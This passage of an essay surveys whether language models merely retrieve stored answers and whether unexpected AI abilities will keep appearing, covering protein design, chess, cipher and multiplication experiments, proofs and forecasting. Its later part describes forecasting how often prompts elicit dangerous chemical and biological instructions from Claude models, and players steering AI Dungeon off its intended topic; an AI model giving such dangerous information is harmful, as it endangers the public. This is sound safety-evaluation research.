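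OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports that GPT-6 models proposed protein shapes and sequences themselves, using written reasoning and ordinary programming tools. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), describes an example in which the model first suggested how a small protein might interact with its target, IL-7Rα. The model then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction.

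The first laboratory test covered five human proteins. A company called Onava made 322 of the designs and measured whether they attached to their targets. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, gives the results by target:

| Target | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
| PD-L1 | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 |
| TrkA | 1 |
| Total | 35 of 322 (10.9%) |

GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of these proteins, a specialised model called SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, selected which designs to make. The 10.9% therefore measures how well the four models worked together. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model that generates shapes, reported 19%, but the experiments were different, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

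In a second experiment, the GPT-6 models received known protein structures and chose new amino acid sequences for them. For two targets, 85% and 62% of the resulting proteins bound. When the models redesigned parts of existing antibodies, 128 of 182 versions in one set and 179 of 272 in another still bound. These rates are much higher, but the task is easier because it starts from a structure that already works.

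The ability is uneven across computer benchmarks. On a test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of the designs by OpenAI's best internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. But when the internal model had to predict the shape of a whole protein from its sequence, it averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while ESMFold2 scored 0.93. OpenAI warns that the models may have memorised some of the benchmark answers, because the structures were public.

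Binding is only the first requirement for a medicine. OpenAI has published no data on how strongly the proteins bind or whether they are toxic, and calls the work a proof of concept.

It is hard to say how far GPT-6's ability to design proteins was unplanned. らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026), a Japanese news item, quotes OpenAI's view that the models' reasoning and code "suggest they draw on math, physics, chemistry, and biological knowledge", which would make the ability a by-product of broad training. But OpenAI had wanted AI to design proteins for some time, and had earlier trained a specialised model, GPT-4b micro, on protein sequences with added information about their evolution and function. The company has not published how much protein data it used to train GPT-6.

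If GPT-6's training data included many protein structures, its skill is roughly what the developers of a specialised model would have hoped for, and the surprise is that a general-purpose model acquired it too. If the data included few, the case is more like that of the unnamed city, with the model combining knowledge that nobody had put together for it. The laboratory results are the same either way, so only details of the training data could show which explanation is right.

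## Whether retrieval from memory explains these abilities

A sceptic can explain many of these abilities without supposing that a model reasons. Models are trained on far more text than any person could read, so perhaps every question they answer well resembles one whose answer they have stored. On this view, a model that recites the CRC-32 table is itself a much larger lookup table, indexed by prompts.

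### A machine that stores every conversation

Philosophers discussed such a machine long before language models existed. Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued against the idea that intelligence is just the ability to reply sensibly to whatever someone says. That idea grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

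Block imagined programmers listing every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. The list would be enormous but finite, because people type at a limited speed. When the judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with it and types the next line. It repeats this after each of the judge's lines, matching the whole conversation so far, until the hour is up. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's, but Block held that it would have no intelligence, since it only looks up what the programmers wrote. Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. The dispute matters for testing language models because, if Block is right, good answers alone can never rule out a lookup table.

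A language model is too small to be a literal lookup table of conversations. Even if only ten words made sense at each point in a conversation, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible conversations of 100 words, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 could store about 10¹³ bits. Sceptics can more plausibly argue that a model stores many examples in compressed form and answers new questions from the most similar ones.

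Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a times table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot supply 13 × 12. The paper describes two experiments in which models handled cases outside their examples. In one, researchers retrained OthelloGPT with a quarter of the possible games missing from its data. When they tested it on games of every kind, 99.98% of its moves were still legal.

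In the other experiment, researchers gave a language model 60 pairs of colour codes and names from one part of the spectrum and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time. The researchers then rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. A model that relied on stored pairs should have done worse, but this one scored 36%. When they assigned the names at random, it scored 13%.

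Defenders of the sceptical view answer that a lookup table can use approximate matches. For example, a translation program could sort English words by the pairs of letters they contain. Even if it had never seen "kitty", it could translate the word as *chaton* because "kitty" shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten". Yetman replies that such a program must represent the features by which it sorts, so it too has internal representations. That is a fair answer to whether models have representations at all, but it doesn't establish how well they can handle inputs unlike their examples. The translation program can handle only words spelled much like those it has seen.

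### Common tasks and rare ones

The economist Tom Cunningham (2026), in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, offers a version of the view that makes predictions. A model will succeed at a task, Cunningham proposes, "if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks". The theory has two premises:

1. Language models have more training data than people do.
2. They are worse than people at generalising from it.

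Models should therefore be bad at rare tasks. Difficulty matters too, but rarity should predict a model's success better than it predicts a person's. Cunningham's example is "chmess", chess with slightly altered rules. A typical person might be somewhat better at chess than at chmess, but a typical model should be far better at chess, because so much of its skill comes from imitation.

Models do many things that nobody has asked of them before. Cunningham explains this by proposing that a model can do a rare task if the task splits easily into common ones. Hardly anyone has ever asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but each is an ordinary question. Adding this idea makes the retrieval theory much more plausible but also harder to test, since most tasks split into common ones if the pieces are small enough.

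Cunningham uses the theory to explain why models fail at tasks that take people a long time. If 5% of subtasks were too rare for a model to handle, it would complete 60% of tasks with ten subtasks and 8% of those with fifty. But a model that made ordinary slips in 5% of subtasks, whether rare or common, would show the same decline. Cunningham has marked this part of the draft as needing correction. The theory also explains why a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others, since companies train on similar text, but a general ability to reason would produce the same correlation. The prediction about chess and chmess better distinguishes the theory from these alternatives.

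### Chess in unfamiliar positions

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, kept the rules of chess and varied how familiar the positions were. They gave models written descriptions of 1,500 positions and asked for the best move in each. A third of the positions occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third came from ten random moves by each side, and in the last third the pieces stood on random squares. With reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, the models broke the rules this often:

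| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces on random squares | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The rules are the same in the random positions, even if those positions may be harder to play well. Pleiss and colleagues therefore consider the illegal moves their best evidence that the models had not learned the game in a general way. Claude's figures for illegal moves are somewhat inflated, because about 14% of its answers were not in valid chess notation and were counted as illegal. Even so, models evidently rely heavily on familiar patterns when they have little or no room to write out their reasoning.

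GPT-5 played better when it reasoned more. The study measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as 1,000. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average loss fell by 77% in familiar positions, to 12, and by 65% in random ones, to 299. Pleiss and colleagues conclude from the smaller percentage fall in random positions that reasoning mainly amplifies memory. But the loss in those positions fell by about 550 points, against about 40 in the familiar ones, where it was already small. Retrieval can hardly explain such a large improvement in positions that no one has ever played.

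The informal experiment *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3* is closer to Cunningham's example because it used games invented for the purpose, including a "Fantastical Chess". GPT-5 scored 13 points on three classic games and 14 on three invented ones, while the human players' score fell from 14 to 9.5. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, but with so few games it is only weak evidence.

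### Memory and calculation in one answer

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found a task on which memory and calculation produce different patterns of results. They had models decode seven-letter strings in shift ciphers, such as the Caesar cipher, and tested all 25 possible shifts. The models wrote out their work letter by letter.

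| If a model relies on | Its accuracy should |
|---|---|
| Exact rules | Be 100% at every shift |
| Step-by-step work with occasional slips | Fall towards the middle shifts, then recover |
| Memory of well-known ciphers | Peak at a shift of 13 |
| Guessing likely words | Be higher when the answer is a real word |

Accuracy should recover at large shifts because a shift of 25 places backward is the same as one place forward. Decoding a letter with a shift of *n* therefore takes the smaller of *n* and 26 − *n* steps. If each step had a 1% chance of error, a seven-letter word would come out right 93% of the time at a shift of 1 and 40% of the time at a shift of 13. These errors alone would make 13 the hardest shift, but it is also by far the most common one online, because people use it on forums to hide puzzle solutions and spoilers.

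GPT-4 showed all the patterns in the table except the first. Its accuracy fell towards the middle shifts and recovered at the large ones, with a sharp peak at 13. Changing only the answer's probability as a word moved its accuracy from 26% to 70%.

Sometimes GPT-4's final answer did not match its written steps. For example, a model that has decoded the letters S, T, A and Z may still answer "STAY", because that is a word. When the answers were real words, GPT-4 made a mistake in its written steps but still gave the right answer in 55 of 100 cases at a shift of 13, and in 34 at a shift of 4. With nonsense words, it did so in 19 cases at a shift of 13 and 1 at a shift of 4. Memory of the common shift-13 cipher apparently gave it another way to reach the answer.

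Memory was only part of the explanation. GPT-4 got nothing right for most shifts when it had to answer immediately, but averaged 32% when it wrote out the steps. The gain disappeared when it had to write asterisks in place of the decoded letters. GPT-4 was almost perfect at an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters. It is an old model, and its scores are a poor guide to how current models perform, but the experiment shows that recall, guesswork and calculation can all contribute to the same answer.

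A more famous test from the same period is harder to interpret. In March 2023, the philosopher Raphaël Millière gave ChatGPT a program that calculates the 83rd number in the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. According to Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, the model gave the correct output without using a tool, but got the number wrong when Millière asked for it directly. Millière took this as evidence that the model had carried out the program's steps instead of repeating something from the internet.

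ChatGPT may have stored the number even though it answered the direct question wrongly. Recall can depend on the prompt, and GPT-2 produced 25 or 824 digits of pi depending on how it was prompted. Lists of Fibonacci numbers are also common online, often beside programs like Millière's. The 83rd number has 17 digits, and reaching it the usual way takes about 80 additions, each of which needs the result of the one before. A 2023 model could not do nearly that many in a single forward pass. If ChatGPT wrote out the intermediate numbers, it probably calculated the answer, but if it gave the number at once, recall is more likely. The published account does not say which it did. Starting the sequence from two unusual numbers would have been a better test, because no website would list the result.

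### Languages invented for the test

*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* avoids this problem by drawing its languages at random. Each language comes from a machine with three internal states that reads the letters a, b and c and outputs a 0 or 1 after each. One machine treats the letters as 0, 1 and 2 and outputs 1 whenever the running total is divisible by 3. A model received 30 letters and all their outputs except the last, which it had to predict.

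| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Counting what followed the last few symbols earlier on | 93.5% |
| GPT-5, without an explanation | 83.6% |
| GPT-5, told that the language has a three-state machine behind it | 96.7% |
| Trying all the possible three-state machines | 96.4% |

In the second row, GPT-5 lost to simple counting on a task it could not have seen before, but a one-line description of the problem was enough for it to match an exhaustive search. GPT-5 could solve the problem but had failed to recognise what kind of problem it was, so the loss is weaker support for the lookup table theory than it first seems. The explanation helped less on a second task, completing unfinished strings, where GPT-5 rose from 77.9% to 87.5% at best, while counting reached 91.7%.

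GPT-5 can't have retrieved the behaviour of a random machine from memory. Cunningham could reply that finding a small machine that fits some data is a standard exercise in computer science, so the description turned a rare task into a common one. That reply is reasonable, but it depends on the crucial hint the researchers supplied. The theory would be harder to defend if a model could find such a hint without help.

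### Learning to multiply

Researchers can use multiplication to test whether a network has learned a procedure or a set of answers. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 80,800 (0.1%) of the roughly 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, then tested the networks on other pairs.

| What the training contained | Accuracy on new pairs |
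|---|---|
| Problems and answers | Under 1% |
| The same, with written steps that were gradually removed | 100% |
| Problems and answers, with a signal to track running sums | 99% |

The three networks had the same basic design, with only two layers, and none wrote out any steps when tested. A network with twelve layers also scored under 1% after ordinary training.

To see what went wrong, we can number the digits of the two factors *a* and *b* from the right, starting at 0. To find digit *k* of the answer, a network must add every product *aᵢbⱼ* with *i* + *j* = *k*, plus the carry from the previous digit. This running sum is *ĉₖ*. Digit *k* is the remainder when *ĉₖ* is divided by 10, and the next carry is the whole-number part of *ĉₖ*/10. In 34 × 12, the running sums are 4 × 2 = 8, 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 10, and 3 × 1 + 1 = 4 (including the carried 1), which gives 408.

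In a four-digit multiplication, the middle digits of the answer depend on the most products. With ordinary training, the network learned the digits at both ends but never the middle ones. It learned every digit when training included the extra signal, which penalised it unless a simple formula could recover *ĉₖ* from the output of certain attention heads.

Bai and colleagues also looked inside the network that scored 100%. Attention heads in the first layer select pairs of digits and store information about their products at earlier positions in the text. Heads in the second layer then collect the products needed for the answer. In effect, the network has learned a small times table and a procedure for using it, and the procedure lets it answer questions it has never seen.

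These results support Cunningham's second premise, because ordinary training failed to find a general method that the network was able to carry out, but they are evidence against the stronger claim that a transformer can only retrieve. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes the failure as one that even state-of-the-art models share, but the experiment used tiny networks trained only on multiplication. Bai and colleagues themselves cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% after further training on multiplication.

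*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to the way people write the problem down. When the products of the digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid instead of a line of text, each step needs only neighbouring values, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. At 3.6 bits each, those parameters could store about 1,200 bits, while a table of all products of four-digit numbers would take about 2 billion, so the network must be using a procedure.

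### Extrapolation guided by the prompt

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, take a position between pure retrieval and human-like reasoning. They start with the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". A model answers 12, because each example adds an extra 1. In ordinary text, 11 would be by far the most likely continuation, so the model is not simply repeating what it has seen. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues think that models extrapolate from their training data, and that the prompt directs them to the relevant part of it.

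This would explain why unfamiliar wording lowers models' performance so much. GPT-4 solved 35.6% of a set of block-stacking puzzles, but at most 2% after researchers replaced the words for the blocks and moves with unrelated ones. Models can also continue a pattern made of random tokens, which they can't have memorised, but they do worse when those tokens are rare in pretraining text.

The position fits the evidence from ciphers and invented languages better than pure retrieval does. Its weakness is that Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues set no clear limit on how far extrapolation can go. They hold that models can explain and classify what their training covered but cannot apply it to a truly new kind of problem. To change their minds, a test would have to rule out both recall and extrapolation guided by the prompt. They also discount success at any task that developers specifically trained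 the model to do. Since developers train models heavily on mathematics and programming, this could exclude many of the most impressive results in advance.

### Proofs that nobody had written

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

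Claude could not have retrieved this proof, because no proof was known. The individual steps may have been familiar, since each line of a Lean proof applies a rule or an earlier result, and Claude's training presumably covered many of both. But the same is true of proofs by human mathematicians, so anyone who counts this as evidence for the lookup table theory would have to treat all of mathematics as a kind of retrieval.

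A model that knows the steps must also choose which to take. If ten familiar steps are available at each point, an argument of 100 steps can go in 10¹⁰⁰ directions, as many as there were conversations in Block's machine. Lean can reject an invalid step, but it doesn't show whether a valid step helps complete the proof. In a related case, AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao judged in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

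Cunningham's theory allows for rare tasks that split easily into common ones. Proving the Riemann hypothesis did not split easily, since mathematicians had been trying to prove it for 167 years. But some of the direction came from an expert, Levent Alpöge, who guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

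A result from the previous month is better evidence about what a model can do by itself. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method of solving 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time. Many results in computer science assumed it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refutes the hypothesis with a faster method, and an internal Claude model found the core of that method with no human input. The training text would, if anything, have misled the model, because so much of it assumed that no such method existed. The attack on seven-round AES also improved on everything in the literature.

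These results refute the theory that a model can only return stored answers, and they make it hard to argue that people must supply every new idea. They are compatible with the weaker claim that models do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. A few successes on very hard problems do not show how often models fail on easier but unusual ones.

### What would refute the weaker claim

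Cunningham's theory, as stated, is compatible with almost any test result, because a defender can attribute a model's success to "sufficiently similar" tasks in its training data and its failure to the absence of such tasks. To make a real prediction, a defender would have to choose a measure of similarity before the test and specify how much the success rate should fall as similarity decreases.

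The contrast between chess and chmess suggests one way to do this. Researchers could change the rules of many familiar tasks and test both people and models on the old and new versions. The theory predicts that performance will drop more for models than for people. If the drops were about the same across enough tasks, with room to reason, the theory's most distinctive claim would be wrong. Pleiss and colleagues had no human players for comparison, and the informal test with invented games used too few of them.

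Researchers could also train a large model only on text written before some discovery and then ask it to make the discovery itself. This would be expensive, and they would have to remove any later text that hints at the answer. But they could then search the training data for each step of the model's solution and measure how much of it was already there. If the model succeeded and the search found neither the key idea nor anything close to it, even the broad version of the theory would fail.

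## Whether further unexpected abilities should be expected

If models do more than return stored answers, a list of their training data can't tell anyone what they will be able to do. That alone doesn't mean later models will keep surprising people. The argument that they will has four premises:

1. Past models had abilities that their makers did not foresee.
2. Some of these abilities went unnoticed until someone elicited them.
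3. The causes, namely broad data, more training and longer reasoning, are still at work.
4. Nobody has a method that reliably forecasts specific abilities.

It is easy to conclude that future models will have some unexpected abilities. Suppose the next model gains 500 testable abilities, and experts have an independent 99% chance of foreseeing each one. The chance that they foresee all 500 is under 1%. It is harder to predict how often surprises will come, how much they will matter, and whether testers will find them before users do.

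### Remembered surprises and forgotten predictions

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) observed that developers could accurately predict a larger model's average penalty per token, but not what the model would be able to do. For example, the share of correct programs written by Google's models barely rose over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from 6% to 13% when the number of parameters doubled from 68 to 138 billion. Ganguli and colleagues also tried models similar to GPT-3 as recommendation systems. To their surprise, larger models did better, with almost no training data for the task.

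Such examples are a biased sample, because people remember surprises and forget predicted abilities that never came. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026, and only one had come true. AI had not made radiologists obsolete by the predicted date, and it was not smarter than every human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its results are weak evidence about forecasts in general.

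Failed predictions don't seriously weaken the argument. If experts expect abilities that don't arrive and miss others that do, they are bad at forecasting in both directions, which is the fourth premise. But selective memory undermines any estimate of how often surprises happen. To make that estimate, researchers need forecasts recorded in advance, including the unremarkable ones.

### How forecasters have done

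The one prediction listed as a success in the ledger, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, surprised most of the people who had estimated its probability. In a large 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) gave it a probability of 2.3% and experts in the field gave it 8.6%, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks. Across all four, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts gave 24.6%. Four results is a small sample, and they aren't independent because the same general progress contributed to all of them.

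Later forecasts were closer. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey of 421 people, held between November 2024 and January 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The organisers found most respondents through posts on X and a newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior people who expected powerful AI fairly soon.

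Some forecasters overestimated the pace of progress. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted very fast progress from 2025 onwards. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they revised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for the previous year were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, according to Cotra's own scoring in Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours, with an 80% chance that this task length would be below about 40 hours. The best figure at the time was about five hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3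 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions of AI progress over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who read a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well, so some predictions that look like failures were probably just early.

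Forecasters have therefore often misjudged when AI would gain an ability, and they have predicted it too late more often than too early. This is only indirect evidence about abilities that nobody had thought of, because a survey can't include questions about those. By contrast, every forecaster in the tournament knew that an AI might one day win a gold medal in mathematics.

### Whose expectations count

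Whether an ability is unexpected depends on who was forecasting it. The penalty used in pretraining, −log *p*, is a simple measure of how surprised a forecaster should be by an outcome they gave probability *p*. For the gold medal, it is 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts. It would be 0.7 for someone who had given the medal an even chance.

People who follow the field closely still differ a great deal in what they expect of AI. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. After reading it, Tom Davidson wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI was already much better at AI research than Davidson had realised. The same month, METR found that models did badly on open-ended tasks that need judgment, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told reporters that this was no surprise.

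Some of these differences arise because not everyone can see the same evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An ability can therefore surprise outsiders when a company's staff already know about it. Nobody outside Anthropic knows, for instance, whether its staff noticed before Kelsey Piper did that Opus 4.7 could recognise authors.

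This makes the first premise vaguer than it sounds, but not meaningless. A developer's surprise matters for testing, because developers choose what to test before a release. Whether somebody at the company knew makes little difference to a regulator or newspaper columnist who has to prepare for what a model can do.

### Abilities that testing missed

Ganguli and colleagues warned that a model's makers and users may be unaware of most of its abilities, because nobody can try every input it could be given. For example, the video game *AI Dungeon* used a version of GPT-3 with further training in fantasy role-play. With the right inputs, players got it to talk about any subject they liked, although its developers had intended it only for fantasy.

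The best objection to expecting more unexpected abilities is that testers have learned from cases like this. For example, reasoning models write out their steps without prompting, so the gap that chain-of-thought prompting revealed in 2022 between performance with and without it has mostly closed. Better testing should also uncover the remaining hidden abilities of any given model.

But people keep finding new ways to elicit abilities. Repeating a question had helped Claude models for well over a year before anyone reported it. The attack on seven-round AES needed encouragement, a team of agents and a large budget. One can reasonably doubt whether an ability that needs so much support was already "in" the model, but the answer makes no practical difference to the owner of a weak cipher. As budgets grow, people will be able to give the same model more support than its developer's testers did.

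### Whether the causes persist

In March 2025, Todd argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and the software that lets models act as agents would all keep driving progress through 2028. All four were still doing so in October 2026. Progress at Anthropic may have sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

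The argument's weakest point, though, seems to be that the way models gain skills has changed. In 2022, nearly all of a model's skills came from pretraining on text that nobody had chosen with particular skills in mind. A large share of recent gains comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. Developers choose those subjects, so they should expect models to improve at them. If training becomes more deliberate, the surprises of the early 2020s could be a poor guide to the future.

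But deliberate training also produces unplanned abilities, such as R1-Zero's checking of its own work and perhaps Mythos's skill at cryptanalysis. Nobody has measured what share of a model's new abilities its developers were aiming for, so it is unclear whether unexpected ones are becoming rarer. They will probably keep appearing while models are still improving at many things at once.

### Steady averages and uneven abilities

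Overall progress can look predictable. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's research and development from end to end. If progress has followed one trend line for years, perhaps people should expect that trend to continue.

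An average can rise steadily even when every score in it changes suddenly. Suppose an index is the mean score on 200 tasks, and a model's score on each task goes from 0% to 100% within a single month. If four tasks make this jump every month, the index rises by a steady two points a month for more than four years. A forecaster who extends the line will predict the index correctly but won't know which four tasks come next. A single jump moves the index by half a point, which is easy to mistake for noise, and an ability that none of the tasks test doesn't move it at all.

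Ganguli and colleagues compare forecasting a model's performance to forecasting the weather, where seasonal averages are much easier to predict than conditions on a particular day. Any one task is such a small part of what a model does that performance on it can change quickly while the overall average barely changes.

Real models are uneven in this way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update found continued exponential progress on tasks with checkable results. But when models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

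It is also unclear how steady the overall trend is. A month after the Google report, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The two statements can both be true if AI's help has offset what would otherwise have been a slowdown. Either way, the objection from smooth progress counts against the claim that models as a whole will leap ahead without warning, but does little to weaken the claim that people will keep discovering particular abilities they had not expected.

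### Predicting an ability before it appears

Forecasters are best at predicting abilities that current models already show to some degree. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's scores from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Forecasters have no trend to extrapolate when every existing model does no better than chance.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get a curve. Further training on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and the more examples a model gets, the weaker it can be. They describe a model's score by

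score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *L* is the model's pretraining loss, *B* is the score from guessing, *A* sets how fast the score climbs and *E* is the loss at which it starts to climb. Their method has four steps:

1. Take copies of a small model saved at different points in its pretraining.
2. Train each copy further on the task, with different numbers of examples, *D*.
3. Fit a formula for how the starting point moves with the number of examples, *E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*.
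4. Read off *E* for the handful of examples that fits into an ordinary prompt. This is the loss at which future models should acquire the ability without any special training.

They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, using only copies with 3 billion parameters to predict when versions with 7 and 13 billion would rise above chance. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. By leaving out the later copies, they also measured how early the prediction works:

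| Test | Compute needed for the ability, relative to the models used to predict it |
|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K, mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

These predictions concern abilities that the small models did not show, and many researchers had thought such predictions impossible. But they reach only a short way ahead. GPT-3's largest version took over 13 times as much compute as the next largest, so even a fourfold lead in compute would not have covered the gap. Snell and colleagues also tried a harder programming test, on which no size of Meta's LLaMA 2 solved more than 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), but had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this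 on.

It is unclear why the further training works. It may speed up a change that pretraining would have caused later, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. If the second explanation is right, the method can also be used to test for hidden abilities.

Other methods rely on different data. Snell and colleagues describe one by Ruan and colleagues, who use correlations between the scores of many families of public models, so forecasters need not train their own series of models. Berti and colleagues list several more, including PASSUNTIL, which samples answers from a small model until one is correct. This lets forecasters measure, and then extrapolate, success rates that an ordinary test would record as zero.

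All of these methods need a test for the ability, and the method of Snell and colleagues also needs training examples. In 2021 they could have helped someone forecast when models would solve word problems, but they could not have prompted anyone to check whether a model recognises columnists from 125 words. The fourth premise is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can forecast any specific ability, but it is about right for abilities that nobody has named.

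### Forecasting rare behaviour

Another approach starts with something a model can do but almost never does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, wanted to know whether any of the many prompts a model receives after release would get it to give dangerous information, when none had done so in a small test. For each prompt *i*, let *pᵢ* be the probability that a sampled answer shows the behaviour. If users send *n* prompts once each, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

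1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*).

Most of the risk usually comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts rises. They found that −log *p* for the worst prompt falls roughly as a power of *n*, which means that each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by the same factor. With invented numbers and a factor of two thirds, a forecast looks like this:

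| Number of prompts | Probability for the worst prompt | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

A tester who sampled each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no successes. But extrapolating the trend in those prompts' tiny success probabilities predicts that, among 100,000 prompts, one will work about once in 60 tries.

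Jones and colleagues tried this kind of forecasting on four Claude models, using prompts that asked for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical method was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

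The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did. *PosteriorBench* (2026) notes that real use is larger and more varied than testing. It explores ways to find likely transcripts that contain a rare behaviour without sampling enormous numbers of ordinary ones. These methods also require someone to specify the behaviour first.

### What a failed test rules out

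If an ability appears in each attempt with probability *p*, the probability that it never appears in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*, as in the formula for pass@k. An ability that appears in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never appearing in 100 attempts.

| Attempts | Chance of missing an ability shown in 1% of attempts | Chance of missing one shown in 0.1% | 95% upper bound after no successes |
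|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 26% |
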